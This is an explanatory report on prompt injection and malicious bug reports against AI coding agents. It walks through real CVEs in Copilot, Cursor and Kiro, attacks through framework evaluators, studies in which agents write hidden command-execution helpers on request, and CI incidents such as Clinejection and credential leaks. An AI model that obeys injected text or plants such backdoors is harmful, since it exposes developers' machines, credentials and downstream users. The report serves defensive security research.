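Turning off installation scripts is worthwhile, but it often only delays the attack. A prebuilt Python package normally runs no code during installation. When the agent then runs the tests to check that the import works, Python loads the package and the payload runs. Preventing this requires rejecting the package before the tests load it.

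### A configuration file that starts a program

The last innocent cause was an editor using the wrong copy of Python. The usual fix is to change a settings file in the project's folder, so it's normal for an agent to edit one. But some of these files can also name commands that other programs run later. An editor can have a list of tasks, some of which start when the developer opens the folder. Git, which records changes to a project, runs scripts called hooks at moments such as a commit. An attacker can use injected text to make the agent add an entry to such a file while it fixes the Python setting.

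Agents also start programs from the configuration file for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A small program called an MCP server provides each tool, and the file lists the command that starts each server. Anyone who can add an entry to the file can have a command of their choice run as though it were a tool.

Security researchers have found flaws of this type in GitHub's Copilot, in Cursor and in Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot could create and change files in a project without approval, and the changes went straight to disk. One settings file accepted an experimental option that switched off every confirmation. An instruction planted in a source file, web page or issue could tell Copilot to add the option and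 then run a command. The settings file's only role was to remove the prompt that would have stopped the payload, an ordinary shell command.

Embrace The Red reported this vulnerability on 29 June 2025, two other researchers found it independently, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists only Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14, before 17.14.12, as affected. The demonstration used a different editor, Visual Studio Code, so a security team relying only on the record could have overlooked the vulnerability there.

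Cursor's flaw, CVE-2025-54135, ran the payload directly. According to MITRE's (2025) record, Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited a dotfile, which often holds settings, but not before it created one. If a project had no MCP configuration yet, injected text could have the agent create one, and the command in it would run. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how a single message hosted elsewhere could trigger this. The developer couldn't prevent it by rejecting the edit, because the edit reached the disk as soon as the agent suggested it, according to the finders, quoted by SC Media. Abu gives the fixed version as 1.3 and MITRE's record gives 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum.

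A related flaw in Cursor shows why an approval has to cover the command as well as the tool. Check Point Research got approval for a harmless MCP server and then replaced its command. Cursor had tied the approval to the server's name, so the new command ran every time the victim opened the project.

In Kiro, the agent could use its file-writing tool to write to files that start programs. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2 June 2026) gives the example of the editor's task list, where a command runs when someone opens the folder. AWS fixed this in version 0.11 and says there is no workaround for earlier versions.

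*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) reports a separate Kiro flaw involving the MCP configuration. The developer asks Kiro to fetch a page of documentation and approves the fetch. The page contains instructions in tiny white text that a person can't see but the model reads. Kiro then adds the attacker's program to its configuration as a new MCP server, automatically reloads the file and starts the program. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning about the change, but it reloaded the configuration regardless of the developer's answer.

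The attack worked within one or two attempts. The developer told Kiro to follow the instructions on the page, which made the attack easier than a request for a summary would have. But developers do ask for this when they set up software, and the visible page gave no hint of the hidden instructions. AWS told the finders on 3 April 2026 that it had fixed the flaw, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. Amazon decided not to give the flaw a catalogue number, so searching vulnerability records by number wouldn't find it.

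Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes earlier attacks on Kiro, on the day of the product's release, through an editor settings file and an MCP configuration file. The MCP file in that report appears to be in the project's folder, while the one in Fishbein's report is in the user's home directory. AWS may have protected one location and missed the other, though neither report says so.

Patching one file at a time is a weak approach because many programs read configuration files. Developers also often use several agents on one project, as Embrace The Red notes in its Copilot report, and one agent may be able to change another's permissions or MCP servers. The more general fix is to have a person approve each change before it reaches the disk. That would make a repair agent much slower, so vendors have a reason to prefer a list of protected files, which works only if the list is complete.

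### A value that an agent framework evaluates

An agent can run an attacker's code even if it has no shell. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that passes the contents of the model's tool calls to ordinary functions. If one of those functions is an evaluator, which runs text as code, a value chosen by the model can run as code inside the agent's own process. A deserialiser can have the same effect.

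Early frameworks often ran the model's code on purpose. To answer a mathematical question, for example, a framework would ask the model for a short program, then run it and return the answer. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, built a tool that searched the source code of 11 frameworks for paths from a public function to one that executes code. They found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17.

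Liu, Deng and colleagues also tried to attack 51 applications, chosen because they looked vulnerable. They succeeded with 17, running code on 16 and manipulating a database query on the other. Because the sample was selected this way, the success rate of one third is not an estimate for applications in general. The attacker in their study was a user typing into the application. In a repair agent, the same dangerous value could come from an issue or an error message, without the user intending any harm.

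Later frameworks have also executed values that nobody meant to be code. Microsoft (2026) describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its own open-source framework. The researchers built a hotel finder that searched a small in-memory database. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model supplied "Paris" as the city, and the framework inserted the word into a line of Python, which it then evaluated. An injected instruction could make the model supply a "city" that contained code.

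Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this and added a filter that accepted only one kind of expression, rejected a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions before evaluation. The researchers found a way to reach the operating system without any of the listed names, and a single prompt started a program on the machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected agents that used the Python version of the framework with this database and its default search filter. Microsoft fixed it in version 1.39.4, mainly by listing what an expression may contain, and also added a list of forbidden attributes. A list of what is allowed is the sounder design because the developers don't have to think of every dangerous name in advance. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of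 10, the maximum.

If a repair agent searched past bug reports with the same component as the hotel finder, its search terms would pass through the same filter, and those terms might come from the report of the bug it was trying to fix.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, came from a file-copying function rather than from evaluating the model's text as code. Semantic Kernel could run code in an isolated environment in the cloud, and a helper function on the host machine copied files out of it. The .NET version offered this function to the model as a tool by mistake and let the model choose where to save the file. Injected text could make the agent create a script inside the isolated environment, then copy it to the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time a user signed in. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools in version 1.71.0 and added a check on the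 destination.

The code that reads a tool call can also be vulnerable. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 advisory about remote code execution in vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server. The flaw was in the component that parses tool calls from one family of models. Such a parser processes the model's output before the harness can decide whether to allow the call, and it may run on the model's server instead of the developer's machine.

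It's unclear how common this route is. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts 24 cases of code injection and 22 of unsafe deserialisation among the security advisories it studied. Many such flaws have nothing to do with model output, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often the route occurs.

### A patch that runs after the merge

The payload can also run after the agent has finished. Suppose the stand-in holiday module behaves properly in the tests but contains code that acts only on a live server. The tests pass, a reviewer accepts the patch, and the payload runs when the company next deploys its invoice software. It has the privileges of that software, which may include access to customers' records that were never on the developer's laptop. If the project is a library, the payload may run on the machines of everyone who installs the next release.

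When the attacker's code runs only after the patch is merged, defenders have more time for a person or a scanner to examine the patch. But a sandbox around the agent doesn't stop this attack, because the patch is meant to leave the sandbox. Researchers have tested whether a bug report alone can lead an agent to write such a patch.

### Why checking the command is not enough

Harnesses commonly decide whether to allow a command by looking at its text. In Kiro 1.0, for example, developers write rules that match the beginning of a shell command, as Kiro's documentation explains. Without custom rules, Kiro automatically runs read-only Git commands and asks about other shell commands, according to Kiro's *Agent Focus, Permissions, Custom Agents, and More*.

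A rule that checks only the text of a command can catch one that erases a disk or downloads a script from an unfamiliar address. It can't distinguish a safe test run from a dangerous one, because the command is the same and the danger is in the files that the test runner loads, which may be old or new and written by the agent or someone else. An installation command includes the package's name, but the rule doesn't examine the code in the package or its dependencies.

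An agent that writes a configuration file may issue no command at all, because the editor or the harness starts the program later. Git can make even a harmless command dangerous, because its configuration can name helper programs that Git starts during some read-only operations. A framework that evaluates a search term doesn't use a shell, so there is no command for a rule to check. When a merged patch runs, the agent's session is over and the command comes from a different machine.

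An agent has to run tests to do its job, and those tests can load any code, so a longer list of forbidden commands wouldn't solve this. The missing checks have to happen at other points, for example when the agent writes a file, the installer chooses a package or a new process tries to reach the network. Kiro 1.0 has separate rules for file writes based on the file's location, which address the configuration route if they cover every relevant file.

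Another possibility is to rely on the agent to notice the payload, which it often has the opportunity to do. When it writes the malicious module, configuration entry or patch itself, the text passes through the model before anything runs. It could usually open existing code before running it, and it could download a package and inspect the contents before installing it. But reading everything would take a long time, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that agents overlook well-disguised code even when it lies directly in the path of their task.

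### The seven routes compared

| Route | What starts the process | When | With whose privileges | What the agent could have seen beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell command | The harness, through a shell | At once | The account running the agent | The whole command, but not anything it downloads |
| Code the agent writes | The test runner or build tool | At the next test run or build | The account running the agent | All the code it wrote |
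| Code already in the repository | The test runner, or any program that loads the project | When something imports or calls the code | The account running the agent | The code, if it opened the right file, but not anything the code downloads |
| Package installation | The installer, or the test runner if the payload waits for an import | During installation or at the first import | The account running the installer, usually the agent's | The package's name and source, and its contents if it downloaded and inspected them first |
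| Configuration file | The editor, Git or the harness | When the program reloads the file, the developer opens the folder or Git reaches a hook | The account running that program, usually the developer's | Everything it wrote to the file |
| Value evaluated by a framework | The framework, inside its own process | When the framework handles the tool call | The account running the framework, possibly on a server | The value it supplied, but usually not what the framework does with it |
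| Merged patch | A CI service, a deployment or a user of the software | After the session, possibly weeks later | The CI runner, the live service or the user | The whole patch, but not the machine where it will run |

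## Can a bug report make the agent write the vulnerability itself?

In experiments, a bug report can often make the agent write the vulnerability itself. A stranger with a GitHub account files an issue that asks for an insecure change, and the agent makes that change as part of its repair. The attacker doesn't need access to the repository or a malicious package, because the agent writes the payload or introduces a flaw that the attacker can exploit later.

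Suppose the invoice project's bug with 29 February is still unfixed, and an attacker reports it. The description is accurate and the steps to reproduce the bug work. Near the end, the attacker adds a requirement that the date function also call a small helper for plugging in a company's own calendar program. An agent that accepts all of this fixes the bug and writes the helper, which runs whatever program is named in a setting. The tests pass because none of them uses that setting.

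An attacker could put the same code in a pull request, but maintainers expect to check a stranger's code. They are less suspicious of a stranger's bug report, and the patch then comes from a tool they chose.

The agent has little basis for rejecting a malicious issue, since issues are supposed to tell it what to change. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes an assistant that compared the error messages, stack traces and suggested edits in an issue with the code in the repository. When they disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. The testers could also hide instructions in the issue's formatting, where the assistant would read them but a person looking at the page would not see them.

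A little evidence suggests that people have tried this outside the laboratory. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text aimed at agents and found 43 attacks, including a feature request that concealed a backdoor. Some of these attacks looked like the work of security researchers. A search for hidden text would miss a harmful requirement written in plain view, as in the invoice example.

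### Fifty-one malicious reports

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair*, tested whether a bug report can make an agent write a vulnerability. They used private copies of five Python projects: Django, Flask, pip, Requests and scikit-learn. Devstral, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home computer, wrote 51 malicious reports, and SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, tried to resolve each one.

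SWE-agent produced a patch every time. Two security experts reviewed the patches and judged that 46 of them (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

| What the report asked for | Reports | Attacker's goal met | Patch failed the tests | Best single filter flagged the report | Copilot raised a security concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work unrelated to the project | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
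| Pointless changes | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Test code that leaks secrets or contacts an outside machine | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Insecure code in the project itself | 14 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Removal of an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 51 | 46 | 12 | 24 | 30 |

Thirteen of the reports only wasted effort, for example by having the agent add a file with the digits of pi spelled out in English. Of the 38 that threatened security, 33 (87%) succeeded.

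Unlike the invoice example, many of these reports contain no real bug, and the harmful change is the supposed fix. After one report that a recent security fix in Django was rejecting legitimate web pages, the agent removed the fix. This request is hard to judge because security fixes sometimes break things and maintainers sometimes withdraw them.

The ten reports about test code come closest to remote code execution. They led the agent to write tests that could leak secrets or run an attacker's commands when a CI service ran them. All ten succeeded, meaning that the experts found the harmful logic in the patch, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as low as about 70%. Whether the tests would do damage depends on how well the project isolates its CI runner.

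Of the 38 patches for security attacks, only 11 failed the project's test suite. Another 3 added failures that the project would have tolerated, and 24 caused no new failures. The tests did best against patches that removed security fixes, probably because a careful developer adds a test for the old weakness along with the fix. They caught none of the malicious test code, since a test suite can't be expected to reject a patch that adds a passing test.

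### What the filters and Copilot caught

A project can also check the report before passing it to the agent. Przymus and colleagues tried several ready-made filters, small models trained to recognise attacks on other models. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 3 of the 51 reports between them, IBM's Granite Guardian caught 5, and Meta's Llama Guard caught none. These filters are designed to detect harmful content or attempts to override a model's instructions, and a polite request to remove a length check is neither.

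OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, did better with a short prompt asking whether anything about the issue was suspicious. It flagged 24 reports (47%) when it answered in free text and 18 (35%) when it had to answer in a fixed format. But it caught all ten reports about test code in the fixed format and missed two in free text.

A filter is only useful if it rarely flags ordinary issues. Przymus and colleagues ran the same prompts on 100 existing issues from the Requests project. When o4-mini answered in free text, it wrongly flagged three. With the fixed format, it flagged one, which asked about bypassing a security check and arguably deserved review. GPT-4.1-mini, answering in free text, flagged 34% of the ordinary issues but only 24% of the malicious ones.

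Even a 3% false-alarm rate can be high when attacks are rare. If one issue in a thousand is malicious, a filter with o4-mini's free-text rates raises about 64 false alarms for every attack it catches, and a maintainer would probably stop reading the alerts. The fixed format looks like the better choice for most projects, despite its lower catch rate. However, 100 issues from one project are little evidence for either figure.

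After the repair, two more tools examined each patch. CodeQL, GitHub's program for finding known dangerous patterns in code, flagged none of the 51. GitHub's Copilot, used as an automatic reviewer, raised a security concern about 30 (59%). That figure overstates Copilot's performance, because only one patch had a security comment among those Copilot showed prominently, and 17 had one that Copilot marked as low-confidence and hid until someone clicked on it. The false-alarm test covered the filters but not Copilot, so it's unclear how many harmless patches would receive similar comments.

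The best filter and Copilot together caught 35 of the 51. Of the 38 security attacks, they missed two cases of insecure code and five removals of a security fix.

People might be better at spotting these attacks. An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance. On a closer look, they thought the requests for test code and insecure code were obvious attacks, because a request to send all of a machine's settings to an outside server is hard to justify. The attacks that came closest to remote code execution were therefore among the easiest to recognise on a careful reading.

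### Three hundredths of a cent against 87 cents

Przymus and colleagues put the average cost of generating a report at about $0.0003 and the average cost of a repair at $0.87. At these prices, an attacker who spends one dollar can generate about 3,400 reports, and a project that let its agent work on all of them would spend almost $3,000.

They conclude that the economics favour attackers. This is clearly right for attacks that aim to waste money, though a project can limit the damage by capping how many issues the agent takes from strangers. The ratio matters less when the aim is to plant a vulnerability, because one good report is enough and an attacker would hardly care if it cost a thousand times more.

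A project that can afford the agent can also afford to filter issues, so the ratio isn't an argument against filtering. Checking an issue with o4-mini cost about $0.0027, which is nine times the cost of writing a report but only 0.3% of the cost of the repair that follows. The comparison leaves out the larger expense, which is the time people spend on false alarms and reading patches, as well as the attacker's labour, such as choosing the insecure code to plant.

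### A real bug with a harmful addition

Two studies from 2025 tested the version in the invoice example, where the bug is real and the attacker adds something to it.

Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, appended a suggestion, worded like a developer's advice, to issues from SWE-bench, a collection of past GitHub issues with tests for checking repairs. The attacker had one attempt at each issue. An attack succeeded if the patch fixed the bug, passed all the tests and contained the intended weakness. The most effective suggestion was to log more data for debugging, which can expose sensitive information. It worked in 40.7% of cases on OpenHands with GPT-5 mini.

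Suggestions that would let an attacker run code were generally less successful. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* reasonably suggests that this is because agents routinely add logging but are trained to avoid functions that run text as code. Across all four kinds of weakness, the average success rate was only 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, the most susceptible of the four models.

Between 4.3% and 6.0% of the correct patches contained a weakness even when nobody had altered the issue. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) also found command injection and unsafe deserialisation in patches that SWE-agent wrote for ordinary issues. Agents do worse on tasks that are easy to get wrong. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* collected 186 feature requests for which human programmers had written vulnerable code. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57% of them and secure code for 11.8%. So a vulnerable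 patch isn't proof of an attack, and a reviewer who notices a flaw caused by an attack may take it for an ordinary mistake.

An experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that watching the agent's actions wouldn't reveal the attack. They gave the agent the altered issue but forced its intermediate steps to match those of a clean run. With the model Kimi K2, the logging attack still worked 47.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% without this constraint. They attribute this to traces of the issue in the model's internal memory, which is unsurprising because the suggestion was still part of the model's input when it wrote the patch. Without the constraint, a general instruction to write secure code reduced the attack's success rate from 54.2% to 43.3%.

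*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWExploit, a system that aims for a more dangerous result. It rewrites a real issue so that the fix seems to need an extra function. The function runs a command if it receives a particular piece of text and otherwise does nothing. Ordinary tests never supply that text. SWExploit then checks the agent's patch and revises the issue, up to ten times, until the agent both writes the function and connects it to the existing code.

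In the highest reported result, 91% of correct patches contained the vulnerability, but that agent fixed only 11% of the bugs, so about 10% of its attempts produced a patch that was both correct and vulnerable. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same agent fixed 48% of the bugs and 78% of its correct patches were vulnerable, so the attack fully succeeded in about 37% of attempts. The stronger model was more dangerous here because it produced more patches that a project would accept.

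A vulnerability that a scanner detects may still be hard to exploit. Chen and colleagues managed to trigger the planted functions in 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the agent and model. At the low end, 80% of correct patches looked vulnerable, but the team could exploit only 10%. These exploitation rates are minimums, since the team tried only a limited set of inputs.

### SWEADV and what a passing test means

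SWExploit adjusts its text to the agent under attack. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead wanted issues that would work on agents the attacker had never tried. Their benchmark, SWEADV, contains 750 malicious issues, made by altering each of 150 real ones in five ways. The additions lead the agent to write code that runs a command, deserialises untrusted data, writes a file where the attacker chooses, wastes computing time or protects sensitive values with a weak hash (an outdated way of scrambling data).

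Trad and colleagues ran mini-swe-agent on all 750 issues with three different models. They report three rates, each as a share of all attempts:

- The fix rate is the share of patches that pass the tests.
- The injection success rate is the share of patches that contain the planted weakness and connect it to the repaired code.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of patches that do both.

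The attack success rate (ASR), the share of patches that both passed the tests and contained the weakness, averaged 51.7% across the three models. With GPT-5-Mini, about 476 of the 750 patches passed the tests (a fix rate of 63.5%), 613 contained the weakness (an injection success rate of 81.7%) and 394 did both (an ASR of 52.5%). Patches that passed the tests were about as likely to be vulnerable as patches overall, at 83% compared with 82%.

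| Model | Fix rate | Injection success rate | ASR | Vulnerable share of passing patches | Vulnerable share of failing patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% | 77% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first three. For a maintainer who receives one of these issues, knowing that the patch passed its tests changes the probability that it is vulnerable by about one percentage point. The tests check whether the bug is fixed, and the planted code does nothing while they run.

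Better tests of the usual kind would do little to change this. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the collection that SWEADV draws on. The scores of leading agents fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points because many patches that had counted as correct were wrong. But a stricter test of the date function would probably not activate a hidden helper.

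The repairs don't reveal the attack either. GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs from the malicious issues than from the originals (63.5% against 55.3%), possibly because the additions contained useful detail about the code. The other two models fixed slightly fewer from the malicious issues than from the originals.

### How far to trust the 51.7%

Trad and colleagues included a malicious issue in SWEADV only if it had already worked against a stand-in agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each issue, and an agent running the same model tried to fix it. If the resulting patch lacked the intended weakness, Gemini received feedback and tried again. The 51.7% success rate is therefore higher than it would be for first drafts.

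A serious attacker would rehearse too, so the number isn't unfair. Issues rehearsed on one model also worked on three others. But the benchmark gave the attacker help that a real one wouldn't have, because its builders used the official fix for the bug to decide which function the addition should mention. An unfixed bug has no official fix, so the attacker would have to work out the repair first.

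Trad and colleagues also ran SWExploit's older attacks on their three models, and the attack success rate was only 18.8% to 26.4%. They take this as a sign that SWEADV generalises better, but Chen and colleagues had reported that SWExploit's issues transfer well between models. The comparison is shaky because the published SWExploit files contained the issue text for only one of the five attack types, and Trad and colleagues had to reconstruct the rest.

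Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the study, produced a passing but vulnerable patch for 85.4% of the 206 issues it received. Those issues had already fooled all three other models, so the figure can't be compared with 51.7%. Even if Opus 4.5 had resisted every other issue in the benchmark, though, its ASR would have been about 23%. Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more faithfully. Peng and colleagues suspected the same, but a test of a 2025 model on preselected cases can't settle the question.

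### Looking at the issue, the patch or both

Trad and colleagues then tested whether four language models, acting as judges, could detect the attacks. The models received either the issue, the patch with findings from two code scanners (Semgrep and Bandit), or all of these. The table gives averages. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

| Detector | What it examined | Accuracy | F1 score | Share of attacks caught |
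| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, with a list of warning signs | The issue | 62.3% | 70.9% | About 55% |
| Bandit | The patch | 29.3% | 20.5% | 10–13% |
| Semgrep | The patch | 49.5% | 53.4% | 32–40% |
| Language model | The patch and scanner findings | 55.4% | 61.8% | About 45% |
| Language model | The issue, the patch and scanner findings | 65.9% | 72.4% | About 58% |

The study reports the scanners' catch rates, but the language models' rates are estimated from their accuracy and F1 scores, which together imply how many attacks each model missed.

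The judges are better than Trad and colleagues suggest when they describe the 55.4% accuracy as only slightly better than a coin toss. About four-fifths of the test cases were attacks, so accuracy mostly reflects how many attacks a judge caught, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 80%. A coin toss would flag half of all harmless patches, while the judges seem to have flagged only a few per cent. They miss many attacks, but a flag from one of them is useful evidence that a patch is malicious.

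The judge did better when it saw both the issue and the patch. The patch can reveal that a harmless-sounding request is dangerous, and the issue can show that the bug didn't require some odd piece of code. With all the evidence, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught roughly 70% of the attacks. The same judge was right 98.1% of the time on SWExploit's attacks, so a detector's score on earlier attacks is evidently a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

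To find out why the judges missed so many, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the judges' explanations for 600 sampled failures, and people checked some of the results. In 359 cases, the judge accepted the addition as part of a normal repair or feature. In 161, it checked for an open statement of malicious intent and found none. In 19, it identified the danger but attributed it to poor engineering.

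The last two groups suggest that the judges were asked the wrong question. They had to decide whether a request was adversarial, but a patch that runs any command named in a setting is dangerous whether an attacker or a careless colleague asked for it. It would probably work better to ask whether the patch adds any ability that fixing the bug didn't require. None of these studies tried this, and the 359 cases in which the judge labeled the addition legitimate might remain difficult.

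Chen and colleagues recommend a kind of check that doesn't depend on judging the text, though they didn't test it. The hidden code in these attacks stays idle during the tests, so a tool could list every new branch that no test has run and block the patch until someone has examined it. This would create extra work, since legitimate patches also contain untested branches, such as code for rare errors. It also wouldn't catch malicious test code, which runs when the tests do.

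### From a vulnerable patch to remote code execution

Not all vulnerable patches allow remote code execution. Of SWEADV's five attack types, only the command and deserialisation attacks let an attacker run code directly. Writing a file to a chosen place can do so indirectly, for example by replacing a script that runs later. The other two, wasted computing time and weak hashes, are real problems but don't let an attacker run code.

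Even a perfect command-execution patch from SWEADV needs more to go right for the attacker. In the invoice project, all of the following would have to hold:

1. A maintainer, or an automatic rule, gives the stranger's issue to the agent.
2. The agent writes the helper and the patch passes the tests, which is as far as the ASR goes.
3. A reviewer accepts the patch, or the project merges passing patches automatically.
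4. A company installs the new version, and its software calls the repaired date function.
5. The attacker can set a particular environment variable on the company's machine.
6. The invoice software has enough privileges for the command to do harm, and no sandbox stops it.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. SWEADV's planted helper takes its command from an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts, usually from whoever runs the machine. Someone who has only filed a bug report normally can't set that variable, and someone who can set it often has other ways to run code there. Trad and colleagues confirmed that the planted code works when triggered, but their test program supplied the variable itself.

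SWExploit's trigger is more realistic because it arrives as ordinary data. If the repaired function handles text from outside, such as a customer's name on an invoice, the attacker can send the triggering text over the internet. This makes the fifth condition much easier to meet, though the attacker still has to wait for someone to merge and install the patch.

The malicious test code in Przymus and colleagues' study avoids most of the list. It needs an agent that accepts the issue and a CI service that tests the patch before anyone reads it. The code then executes on the CI runner immediately, even if a reviewer later rejects the patch.

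## What can an attacker reach when the repair agent runs in a build pipeline?

An attacker who gets an agent to run a command on a CI runner can use whatever credentials that job holds, and can sometimes tamper with the project's releases. The credentials may include a token for changing the repository, keys for paid services or credentials for publishing packages. The runner is usually a temporary machine that the CI service deletes after the job, but some of these credentials keep working long afterwards.

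In CI, a stranger can also often start the agent by opening an issue or a pull request. On a developer's laptop, the attacker has to wait for the developer to give the agent an issue or project that contains the injected text. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub's public code that found about 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 referring to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 referring to Google's. These counts don't show how many of the workflows let strangers start the agent.

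### From a new issue to a published package

On GitHub, a workflow is a file in the repository that lists which jobs the CI service should run and when. Suppose the maintainers of the invoice project add a workflow in which an agent reads each new bug report, reproduces the bug and proposes a fix. An attack on this workflow would take five steps, and the maintainers' settings affect each one.

1. **Trigger.** The attacker opens an issue. By default, the Claude Code and Codex actions run only for people with write access to the repository, but one setting opens them to everyone. Pull requests have two possible triggers. The ordinary one withholds the repository's secrets when the request comes from a fork, which is a copy under someone else's account. The other, called `pull_request_target`, makes the secrets available, so it suits projects that want automatic review of outside contributions.
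2. **Prompt.** The workflow copies the issue's title and body into the agent's prompt, or the agent fetches them itself.
3. **Tool call.** The agent acts on the attacker's text. The workflow's list of permitted tools decides whether it can run any shell command or only a few.
4. **Credential.** The agent's command reads a key from an environment variable, a file or another process. GitHub also gives each job a token for the repository, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, with permissions that the maintainers can restrict.
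5. **Repository or package.** The attacker uses the credential to change code, publish a release or run up a bill.

In a public repository, the attacker can read the workflow file in advance and see which tools and secrets the agent will have.

### Four permitted commands in Google's own repository

*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's early survey of this weakness for Aikido Security, published in December 2025, reports that the weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. It describes one case in detail, the workflow that sorted new issues in Google's Gemini CLI repository.

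That workflow gave the agent a few tools for printing text and for viewing, editing or commenting on issues, but no general access to a shell. The agent also had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a `GITHUB_TOKEN` that could write to issues and pull requests. Daelman's test issue contained an instruction to add two of these credentials to the issue's text. The agent did so, which would have published them on a public project.

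This was credential theft rather than remote code execution, because none of the attacker's code ran. Daelman used a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days. He also warned that he could almost always obtain a privileged token when Claude Code's action was open to everyone, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. For a similar attack to work on Codex, the maintainers would have to weaken two settings.

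### Clinejection: from an issue's title to the nightly build

Cline is an open-source coding agent with five million installs by its own count. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 read and answered each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it, and Claude could run any shell command. Khan's *Clinejection* explains how an attacker could use a single issue to reach Cline's releases.

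1. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. A title that looked like a tool's error message could tell Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline's repository but led to code in the attacker's fork.
2. The package's installation script ran the attacker's code on the runner. Claude saw the address but not the script.
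3. The job had modest permissions. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, and the only other secret was an Anthropic API key. However, it shared a cache with other workflows on the main branch. CI jobs use this cache to store downloaded dependencies and save time.
4. A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and this job wasn't allowed to delete one. But in November 2025 GitHub had started removing the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache passed 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until the real entries disappeared, then store altered dependencies under the same names.
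5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, another workflow built the nightly version of Cline. It restored its dependencies from the cache, so it would run the attacker's code too. This job held publishing tokens for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions.
6. The nightly tokens could also publish the normal version. The marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm the nightly and normal versions were the same package.

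Khan tested only the start of this chain, in a copy of the repository with his own API key. Claude ran the payload in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He inferred the rest of the chain from Cline's public workflow files and from a cache technique that had worked in his earlier research.

### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. After three more attempts to reach someone, he published his findings on 9 February. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what followed. The team removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced both marketplace tokens correctly but deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token didn't appear on the management page the team checked, which showed no active tokens.

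On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. But one npm token still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The release differed from the previous one only by an added installation script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to a count by the security company StepSecurity cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's editor extensions weren't affected.

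This was remote code execution, because an attacker's command ran on the computers of people who installed the release. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. That seems right for the damage done, but the same script could have copied users' SSH keys.

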